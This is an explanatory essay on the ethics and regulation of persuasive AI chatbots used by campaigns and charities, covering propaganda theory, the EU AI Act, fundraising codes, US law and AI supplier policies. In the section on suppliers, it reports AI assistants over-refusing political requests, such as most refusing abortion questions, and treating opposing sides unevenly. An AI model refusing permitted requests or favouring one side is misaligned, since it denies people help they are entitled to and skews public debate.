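An invented example shows why the fifth step is plausible. Suppose 1,000 residents favour a rent cap, 1,000 oppose it, and a fifth of each group would sign their own side's petition after receiving a plain letter. The council would get 200 signatures for the cap and 200 against. If both sides instead use high-pressure chatbots that double the share who sign, the council gets 400 for and 400 against, so 2,000 people have been pressured and the council has learned nothing new. Now suppose the landlords can afford to have the chatbot text all their supporters, but the tenants' group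 can afford to text only half of its own and sends the rest the letter. The count is then 400 against the cap and 300 for it, and the landlords lead only because they had more money to spend.

Honest argument does much better when both sides use it, because residents hear facts that each side alone would have left out. It also tends to favour whoever has the better case. In the conspiracy experiments, ordering a chatbot to be truthful weakened its case for false theories far more than its case against them. Pressure and floods of unchecked claims don't favour the better case, so a campaign can't treat its success as a sign that it is right. Both sides would also have a powerful tool. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who initially opposed the position they were to discuss supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to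 different groups of humans.

A campaign's staff might use the tactic quietly, hope that their opponents don't, and say that they aren't making a rule for anybody else. They would then be claiming an exception that they would refuse to people who are just as sincere. The only reason they can give for the exception is that they are right, which is also the reason the other side gives.

### Can a rule pick out the causes that really are good?

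An animal welfare campaigner could object that pigs either suffer in crates or they don't, and that a farmer's sincerity doesn't affect whether they do. On this view, only campaigns that are right may use persuasive AI, and others that claim the same permission misuse it. Similarly, some people who claim self-defence are lying or mistaken, but nobody concludes that people may never defend themselves.

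This objection is correct about the ethics of a single act. If a cause is good enough, a manipulative message on its behalf might be justified, even though the other side would say the same about its own. But a court can examine a claim of self-defence afterwards, and mostly has to establish what happened. No court reviews a chatbot's conversations to find out whether its cause was good. In a political campaign, the public is also still trying to decide whether the cause is good. Anyone who wrote a rule naming the good causes would be making that decision for the public, and every campaign would fight to get its cause on the list.

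Another reply is to permit persuasive AI only for causes that save lives. This works well for mosquito nets, since no one opposes preventing malaria, but badly for abortion. An anti-abortion group may believe that it saves a child's life whenever it talks a woman out of an abortion, while an abortion rights group may believe that bans kill women whose pregnancies go wrong. If saving lives justified frightening people or making them feel guilty, both groups could do it to the same pregnant woman. Parents who campaign against vaccines often believe that they are saving lives too.

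The rule could also require strong evidence. Vaccination campaigns would then qualify, and campaigns against vaccines would not. Neither side of the abortion dispute would qualify easily, because much of their disagreement is about the moral status of the fetus, which no trial can settle. This is the best version of the reply, but it allows persuasive AI for the campaigns that need it least. Kerr and colleagues found that a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines led to about the same intentions to get vaccinated as a persuasive one.

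The mosquito-net charity may be an exception, since a donor can accept all the evidence about nets and still not give. But charities that treat cholera or vaccinate children could also show strong evidence, so they would have the same permission, and they ask many of the same donors for money.

### How well do campaigners judge themselves?

If campaigns are allowed to use persuasive AI for a good cause, and they decide for themselves whether their cause is good, the permission is only as reliable as their judgement. Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, observe that people tend to read a message charitably when they share its politics and to see propaganda when they don't. For example, they say that people's politics may affect how they judge Greta Thunberg's angry 2019 speech to the United Nations.

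In a 2012 experiment called "They Saw a Protest", the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a video of a demonstration. They told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that the protesters opposed the military's ban on openly gay soldiers. Whether viewers thought the protesters had obstructed and threatened passers-by depended heavily on whether the viewers sympathized with the supposed cause. People who work for a cause are unlikely to be more neutral about it than these members of the public were.

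Persuaders can also misjudge which methods work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. Coaching improved the study's elite debaters by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. A campaigner who feels sure that only a harsher message will work should therefore test a plain one first.

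### What makes persuasion propaganda?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good end can justify propaganda. Jason Stanley is the most open to the idea that it can. In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), which *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* discusses at length, he describes propaganda as speech that invokes an ideal and moves people by emotional or other non-rational means. He distinguishes supporting propaganda, which helps realize the ideal, from undermining propaganda, which works against the ideal it claims to embody. Stanley calls the civil rights march at Selma democratically acceptable propaganda, because Martin Luther King knew the marchers would meet violence and wanted the media to show it.

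*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* classes Selma as a protest instead, because it is rational to feel for people who meet brutal violence. This dispute is partly about the word "propaganda", since everyone in it approves of the march. Selma also does little to justify a chatbot that misleads people, because the violence Americans saw there was real. Under Stanley's own distinction, a petition chatbot that urges residents to "make your voice heard" and then pressures them into signing undermines the ideal it appeals to, even if the rent cap would be an excellent policy.

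According to *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, a good cause makes no difference to whether a message is propaganda. The paper revises a definition by Sheryl Tuttle Ross. It defines propaganda as a false, misleading or otherwise faulty message that an organization or cause uses to persuade a large group for political ends, when the people behind it know or should know about the fault. One of its examples is a set of songs that protesters sang in 2011 against Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin. A lyric that unfairly called Walker a puppet would count as propaganda even if the protesters were right about everything else.

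The words "should know" mean that even a sincere campaign can spread propaganda. A politician who carefully checks the best climate science and repeats a finding that later proves wrong has not done so, but a true believer who never checked may have. A tenants' group that tells its chatbot to produce as many facts as possible should know that some of them will be false.

Godber and Origgi distinguish propaganda from legitimate persuasion mainly by its method. Legitimate persuasion gives people reasons they can assess, and may add music or emotion. Propaganda misleads people through falsehoods or a slanted choice of truths, serving the persuader's aims at the expense of the audience's interest in believing what is true. Godber and Origgi accept that propaganda can have a worthy end, as Allied propaganda against the Nazis did, but still call its means illegitimate. They are less strict than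 Brown about health messages, and would let officials leave out a very rare side effect of a vaccine if the officials' arguments reflect the overall balance of the evidence.

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) explains why manipulation is especially damaging in a democracy. A democratic government gets its authority from citizens' choices, and a manipulated choice may not express any independent will. Some philosophers Noggle discusses think a slightly manipulative nudge can be justified if it helps the person enough. That defence might justify nudging a smoker to quit, but it doesn't justify pressuring people to sign a petition, because the pressure spoils the evidence of public opinion that the group is trying to collect.

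Noggle also sets out the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion that is neither coercive nor manipulative. Persuaders should offer the reasons that convinced them and be willing to change their minds. Suppose the tenants' group wants a rent cap because it thinks long-standing tenants deserve to stay in their homes. If its chatbot tells a young renter that a cap would make moving cheaper, only because young renters respond to that argument, the group fails the first condition. It fails the second if nobody at the group ever looks at residents' objections.

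Few campaigns would meet Dowding's conditions, with or without AI. Nathaniel Klemp, another political theorist, argues that "strategic persuasion" falls short of ideal discussion but still has a legitimate place in politics. A tenants' group that openly makes a one-sided case could defend its campaign on those grounds, though this would be much harder if it hid its aim.

### Who gains when persuasion is cheap?

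A tenants' group might say that equal rules favor landlords, who already have lawyers and lobbyists, and that a persuasive chatbot would even things up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives this argument some support, because persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals if it becomes cheap and widely available. A group that can't afford 20 canvassers could rent the same model as its opponents.

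The paper also describes two ways AI could strengthen people who are already powerful. Rich organizations may get the most capable models first. And if every campaign can rent those models, the companies that supply them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Suppliers' models already differ a great deal in what they refuse. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT refused to answer about abortion 7% of the time, while five other assistants refused between 76% and 100% of the time. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of its prompts about abortion but only 2.5% of those about Ukraine. These figures show that the choice of supplier can decide whether a group gets any help, but not which campaigns a supplier would turn away. A model that won't give an opinion on abortion might still argue one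 side for a paying campaign.

A model can also help both sides but help one more. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of matching requests from opposite sides of political disputes. Grok 4.3 treated the two sides comparably in 53% of pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. In a separate example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a general attack on Islam and offered a narrower criticism instead. Suppliers could correct much of this, since extra training raised a small model's score from 82% to 98%.

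The wording of a request may matter as much as the cause. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 American and Chinese models for help in gaining power or taking it away. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. So a group that asks for help in giving tenants a voice may be more likely to get it than one that asks for help in weakening landlords, even if both have the same plan. The models refused already dominant users slightly more often than newcomers, which would favour small groups a little.

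The limits AI suppliers set on their models need not follow anyone's idea of a good cause. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-developed models refused political requests about China much more often than identical requests set in other countries. The models were especially likely to refuse requests that would help people act together, even peacefully and in support of the government.

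Cheap persuasion could damage public debate even if every campaign had the same AI. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model of elites who can pay to shift public opinion but don't know which policies they will want later. It predicts that they will push the public towards an even split, where a small push can change the majority, and that they will do this faster if persuasion is cheaper. Real elites may have other aims, and they face opponents and public scrutiny. Still, the prediction is a reason not to assume that heavy persuasion will bring the public closer to agreement.

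### Three tests for contested causes

**Could the campaign defend its tactic in public?** This test is Rawls's publicity principle, which Thaler and Sunstein apply to governments. On a contested question, the answer depends on the audience. Members of the tenants' group might admire a clever way to get busy people to sign, while landlords would call it a trick. The group should therefore have to defend the tactic to residents who oppose the rent cap. Those residents may still oppose the cap, but they should be able to agree that the group is campaigning for it fairly.

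**Would it accept the same tactic from an opponent?** This question is harder to avoid, provided that the group uses its chatbot's actual instructions. An instruction might read "describe the worst outcome you can and ask for a signature at once", which landlords could use as easily as tenants, whereas "We tell people the truth about evictions" sounds like something only tenants could do. The group can swap the sides, much as Phan and colleagues did with their paired requests, and read the result.

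Two ruthless campaigns could pass this test by accepting each other's tricks, even though the residents who would have to put up with both had not agreed to them. The group should therefore also ask whether residents who haven't taken a side would accept the tactic.

A health agency has a better claim than a private group to decide which behaviour to encourage if an elected government told it to do so, for example by reducing smoking, and voters can remove that government. But a mandate to reduce smoking doesn't authorize every way of doing it. A government also weakens its own mandate if it misleads the voters who are supposed to hold it to account. Any permission also passes to the next government, so people who would let today's health ministry frighten parents into vaccinating their children should consider how a minister who distrusts vaccines could use the same power.

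### The petition chatbot

The tenants' group has no mandate, but it is petitioning the council, which has one. The other two tests distinguish fairly clearly between the group's instructions.

| Instruction to the tenants' chatbot | What the landlords' version might write | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the case for the cap, and say what opponents expect | "Supporters hope for lower rents. We expect fewer homes to let, and here is why." | Yes |
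| Send people who want to sign a link at a time that suits them | "Shall I send the link now or this evening?" | Yes |
| Collect easy agreements, then present signing as the only consistent step | "You said families need homes. Then you'll want to sign against the cap." | No, because a person can agree and still have good reason not to sign |
| Don't reveal that the aim is a signature | "I'm just here to chat about housing." | No, because neither group would want its own supporters to face this unwarned |

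Emotional stories are harder to judge. The chatbot might tell residents about a real family who lost their home when the rent went up, and the landlords could reply with the story of a real widow who lives on the rent from one flat and fears losing it. Godber and Origgi would probably allow both stories if the chatbots also gave residents the wider facts. The group's story would mislead residents if the group picked the family because its case was extreme and let residents think it was typical.

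The group could settle some of these cases by showing its volunteers the landlords' version of each message without telling them that it came from swapping the sides. If most of the volunteers call a message manipulative, the group should delete the instruction that produced its own version.

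## How laws, charity codes and AI companies treat good causes

To give good causes more freedom to persuade, lawmakers would first have to define which causes are good, and hardly any have tried. A persuader's sincerity almost never affects which rules apply. The main laws that apply to persuasive AI make exceptions for scientific research, police work and medical treatment. American telephone rules also favour charities, regardless of how much good each one does.

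The rules sometimes take a campaign's results into account, and its subject matters too. Lawmakers and regulators wrote most of these rules with shops, fundraisers or elections in mind, so they apply very unevenly to the three invented campaigns.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI, and the ban covers charities and public bodies as well as companies. Violators can be fined up to €35 million, or more if they are very large businesses. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into several conditions, and an AI system is prohibited only if it meets all of them.

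| Condition | What meets it | Can a good purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | Messages too brief or faint to notice, methods designed to exploit biases or weaknesses, or false or misleading information | Hardly, because nobody needs to intend any harm |
| Distorted behaviour | People become much less able to make an informed decision, and do something they would not otherwise have done | Only indirectly, if people understand the technique and agree to it |
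| Significant harm | A serious physical, psychological or financial effect on that person or on someone else, which has happened or is reasonably likely | Yes, if the benefits make significant harm unlikely |

Good intentions don't excuse manipulative techniques. The European Commission describes a chatbot whose maker wants to help people live healthily, but which pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. The chatbot is illegal if this could foreseeably give someone a heart attack and the maker has not taken proper precautions. The Commission's examples of manipulation also include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. A message about a smoker's own daughter, sent when cravings are worst, could well qualify.

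Such a message would probably still be legal, because of the condition about harm. One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the case of the invented health agency, is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to give up bad habits such as smoking. Quitting causes them some discomfort and stress, but the Commission concludes that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it.

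This is the closest the guidelines come to allowing manipulation for a good cause, but it permits less than it seems to. The Commission doesn't deny that the technique is manipulative, and it warns that other EU laws still apply. It also weighs the smoker's discomfort against the same smoker's health, so the mosquito-net charity can't use that reasoning to weigh a donor's loss against a child's life. The charity would seldom need to, though, because losing £10 a month does most donors no significant harm.

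The example is also a little strange, because the Commission says the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits, but subliminal techniques are hidden by definition. The Commission also says the ban exists to protect people's autonomy, yet a system that badly damages someone's autonomy stays legal if it does no serious harm to their health or finances. The law therefore deals mostly with harm, rather than with the disrespect that some people think makes manipulation wrong.

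An agency has a more respectable defence if people have consented. The Commission says that an app may use subliminal techniques to teach a language if it is open about them and users freely agree. Doctors may use such techniques in psychological treatment if they follow medical standards and get the patient's explicit consent. An agency could use a similar argument to defend sending stern night-time messages to smokers who had asked for them, but not to everyone on the clinics' lists.

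A companion ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system exploits that vulnerability in a way that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm, even if the system uses no subliminal or deceptive technique. The Commission treats less harm as significant in these cases, because a loss that most adults could absorb may be serious for someone vulnerable. A charity whose chatbot signed up a widower with dementia for several monthly gifts would therefore face more legal risk than one whose chatbot pressed a healthy donor just as hard.

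The Act exempts AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, and the Commission says this allows studies of how people react to deceptive or subliminal messages. The experimenters on r/changemyview could have argued that their system qualified, although they would still have had to follow the ethical standards for research. A charity can't qualify by studying its own campaign if the campaign is also meant to raise money, because research is then not its sole purpose.

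### The duty to say that a chatbot is an AI

Article 50 of the same Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that July, delayed a different duty by giving older systems until 2 December to put machine-readable marks on the content they generate, as the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* explains. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay doesn't cover systems that interact directly with people.

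The European Commission's guidelines (2026) list only two exceptions. One is for systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime. The other is for conversations in which it is obvious that an AI is replying, which the Commission takes to mean that an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. A text message from a charity clearly wouldn't qualify, because a volunteer could easily have written it.

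A good cause doesn't remove the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, so a health agency in the EU can't let smokers think a nurse is texting them. The agency may even have to disclose this more often than others do. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice and conversations with people in distress. The chatbot must also identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks.

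The Commission rejects notices that refer vaguely to an "assistant" or appear only in the terms and conditions. The Wisconsin election texts, which called their author a "virtual assistant", might have failed this test in Europe.

The Commission requires more of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as handling correspondence. An agent must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A campaign chatbot that texts thousands of people on an organization's behalf seems likely to count as an agent. If it does, EU law requires it to disclose two of the three facts that make up full disclosure.

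Article 50 does not require disclosure of the aim, which mattered most in the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. But in its guidelines on manipulation, the European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives. A tenants' group that hid its aim would therefore find it harder to argue that its chatbot was persuading people rather than manipulating them. It would need that argument only if the chatbot was also likely to do serious harm.

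The duty under Article 50 falls on the system's provider, and few small charities know whether they are one. A charity that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider, but if it uses a texting company's product, that company must design the product to identify itself as AI.

Another EU law may restrict the tenants' group more. According to the Commission's summary, organizations that target online political advertising may use personal data only if they collected it from the people concerned, with their explicit consent. The law's definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. If the group's texts meet that definition, the group could not use answers from its housing survey to decide which argument to send each resident, unless residents had agreed to that use.

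### British fundraising rules

British charities face a stricter rule about honesty because they are charities. The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, applies to fundraising for charitable, philanthropic or benevolent purposes. Attaching extra duties to a good cause is broadly consistent with Blumenthal-Barby's argument about trusted organizations.

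The code forbids fundraisers to mislead donors by leaving out information, giving inaccurate information or exaggerating. For example, a fundraiser must not claim that a gift will help a particular child if the charity may use it for something else. This example closely fits the invented donation chatbot, but the chatbot's story would probably be legal under the AI Act because it costs each donor so little.

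Other rules cover how the chatbot talks to donors. Fundraisers must not put undue pressure on people or be unreasonably persistent, and must accept a request to end the conversation. They need evidence for any claim, stated or implied, that donors are likely to take literally, so a chatbot may not make up the price of a net. They must also take reasonable steps to let donors make an informed decision.

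The regulator has deliberately left "undue pressure" undefined, as it was when MacQuillin and Sargeant complained about it. The 2025 code has far fewer detailed rules than its predecessor and leaves fundraisers to interpret words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" for themselves. The code can therefore apply to methods that nobody foresaw, but a charity writing a chatbot's instructions has to guess how the regulator would judge a line like "Imagine if she were one of them."

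The code has a section on people in vulnerable circumstances. Withers' *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for donors in vulnerable circumstances* reports that the regulator's separate guidance defines vulnerability as being especially susceptible to harm because of personal circumstances. The code also forbids fundraisers to take advantage of a donor's mistakes. A charity therefore shouldn't keep all of the widower's monthly gifts, even though he agreed to each one.

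In December 2025 the Fundraising Regulator issued *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, which makes charities responsible for whatever their AI produces, including its mistakes. Charities should assess the risks before using a tool, involve their trustees, and preferably run a small test that doesn't affect real donors. Staff should check AI-written content before it goes out. They can't check live conversations in advance, so the regulator asks charities to monitor and audit chatbots and telephone voicebots.

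The guidance on disclosure is more flexible than EU law. A charity should be more open about its use of AI when the risk of misleading donors is greater. A policy on its website is sometimes enough, but in other cases it must tell donors about the particular use.

That makes sense for a charity that uses AI to tidy the grammar in a newsletter. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the charity judges the risk and gains from judging it low. A donor who gets a friendly text won't look up the charity's AI policy before replying. Donors are likely enough to mistake the chatbot for a volunteer that the charity ought to say in the text that it is AI, but the guidance leaves that decision to the charity.

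The code's rules also aren't legally binding. The regulator can investigate a charity, publish what it finds and ask the charity to stop using the Fundraising Badge, which signals commitment to the code. Many charities dread such publicity, though an organization with little reputation to lose might not. The code covers only fundraising, so it doesn't apply to a stop-smoking chatbot, or to a petition chatbot until it asks for money.

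Britain's advertising code comes closer to giving good causes an exception. It forbids advertisers to cause fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and even justified fear must not be excessive. Saving smokers' lives seems an obvious justification, but it isn't always enough. In 2007 the Advertising Standards Authority ruled against government posters that showed smokers with fish hooks through their mouths, because the posters could distress children. It is less clear whether the code covers what a chatbot writes in a private conversation.

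### American law

American lawmakers have mostly required bot disclosure in sales and elections. California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to mislead them about the content of its message and so sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An organization is not liable under the law if it clearly discloses the bot.

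A charity or a tenants' group could probably pass its chatbot off as a volunteer without breaking this law, because a donation isn't obviously a purchase and a petition to a city council isn't a vote. Maine's 2025 chatbot law also concerns trade and commerce. California passed a broader disclosure rule in 2025, but only for companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. A very warm stop-smoking chatbot might come close to that definition, but one that collects signatures in seven minutes would not.

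Federal consumer protection law has a similar gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its main statute generally covers only organizations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. It mostly doesn't cover genuine charities, though it does cover the commercial fundraisers they hire.

State laws against deceptive fundraising partly fill this gap. In 2003 the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for fraud. They had kept 85% of donations while allegedly telling donors that much of the money would go to Vietnam veterans. A charity could face the same kind of claim if it led thousands of donors to believe that a named child depended on their gifts when the child didn't.

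The US Constitution protects honest fundraising and advocacy more than ordinary advertising, which helps explain why lawmakers have left much of it unregulated. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past collections had reached charities. But it indicated that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A law requiring a donation chatbot to say "I'm an AI" looks closer to the second kind of disclosure.

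American telephone law exempts charities from some restrictions. The national Do Not Call list, which lets people block sales calls, doesn't cover calls from charities or political groups. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the law on robocalls, which usually requires consent in advance. But the commission's rules let tax-exempt nonprofits make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without consent.

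These exemptions make it easier for a charity to call people, but they don't let it lie to them or bully them. They also depend on the caller's legal status, so nobody has to decide whether the charity's work does any good.

### What AI companies allow

Most campaigns use AI models supplied by other companies, so those companies' policies can matter as much as the law. Daisychain offers models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now take different approaches to politics.

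OpenAI restricts political campaigning by subject. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Staff may use the models to summarize research or draft a speech that a person will give. They may not use them to automate texts, tailor messages to groups of voters, or run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. Tailored messages are prohibited even if a person reviews them before they go out.

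The restrictions apply to every user, with no exception for charities. An election chatbot like the one in Wisconsin would break them even if it were completely honest. OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, a reason that doesn't depend on whether a particular campaign deserves to win.

The rules are less clear about a rent-cap petition. If the cap is on the ballot, the tenants' chatbot is banned. If the group is only petitioning the council, the chatbot isn't campaigning by this definition, but OpenAI also prohibits lobbying, which might include gathering signatures to put pressure on councillors. OpenAI's *Ad policies* define political content more widely, to include persuasion and mobilization about public policy. The company could clarify whether its chatbot rules are meant to cover these too.

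An earlier, stricter Anthropic policy forbade people to use the company's models to promote any political candidate, party, issue or position, or to sway public opinion on specific legislation. It would have ruled out both the tenants' chatbot and the landlords'. In 2025 Anthropic reconsidered these broad bans, as it explained in its *Usage Policy Update*. The newer policy concentrates on uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes", according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*.

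The newer rules therefore focus mainly on a campaign's methods. They forbid lobbying or advocacy that uses fabricated information, and automated messages to voters or officials that hide their artificial origin. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* confirmed that customers may not run deceptive political campaigns or create fake content to influence political debate. These rules seem to allow an honest petition chatbot.

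Each approach avoids judging whose cause is good. OpenAI's also prohibits some campaigns that do nothing wrong, such as a chatbot that accurately explains a ballot measure and says which side it works for. Anthropic's permits that chatbot but requires someone to decide what counts as deceptive. A tenants' group could tell its chatbot to identify itself as an AI, state only true facts about rents and never mention that the group wants a signature. Theorists of manipulation disagree about whether that is deception.

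Outside politics, OpenAI has a general rule that sounds tougher than the European ban. The November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids using its services to manipulate or deceive others or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The rule doesn't require significant harm, so the donation chatbot's false story would break it even if every donor could easily spare the money. But the policy works only if it is enforced, and a supplier that sees thousands of individually pleasant messages may not notice that the charity has misdescribed its own fund.

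### The three campaigns under these rules

In the table, each invented campaign runs where the rule applies and uses the doubtful tactic described at the start.

| Rule | Stop-smoking chatbot | Donation chatbot | Petition chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Probably legal, because quitting benefits the smoker | Probably legal, unless it costs a vulnerable donor a lot | Probably legal, because signing seldom does the signer serious harm |
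| EU chatbot disclosure | Must say it is an AI, probably more than once | Must say it is an AI | Must say it is an AI |
| British fundraising code | Doesn't apply | Forbids the story about the named child, and undue pressure | Applies only if it also asks for money |
| California's 2018 bot law | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply to a council petition |
| OpenAI's policies | Must not manipulate or exploit the smoker | Forbid the story about the named child | Forbidden if the cap is on the ballot; otherwise unclear |
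| Anthropic's political rules | Don't apply | Don't apply | Allow honest advocacy |

These rules restrict the petition chatbot least, although its cause is the most disputed. It leads residents through a series of small agreements without telling a plain lie about rents or doing what a court would call significant harm. The tenants' group isn't selling anything or raising money, and the petition isn't an election. Lawmakers have good reason to be wary of policing political argument, but as a result, a charity asking for £10 faces clearer limits than a group trying to change the law.

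The rules can also miss wrongs that are small for each person but large in total. The European Commission says the number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant, but the effect on each individual must be significant too. A chatbot that put a little unfair pressure on each of 50,000 donors would therefore not meet that standard. The British code might not stop several charities from together sending someone as many letters as Olive Cooke received, because its rule against unreasonable persistence applies to each fundraiser separately.

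None of these rules plainly requires every persuasive chatbot to state its aim at the start. Such a requirement would be easy to meet, since the organization has already written the aim into the chatbot's instructions, and it would apply to tenants and landlords alike.

Finally, regulators depend heavily on complaints, and people complain about what they notice. Someone who gets 400 letters will notice, but a resident who signs a petition after a pleasant chat with a one-sided chatbot may never suspect there was anything to complain about, and a smoker can't tell that other patients received a gentler version. The Fundraising Regulator's request that charities audit their own chatbots is a sensible response, though it relies on charities to report their own faults. The council that receives a petition could do some of the checking by asking organizers whether a chatbot collected any of the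 signatures and, if so, requiring a copy of its instructions.
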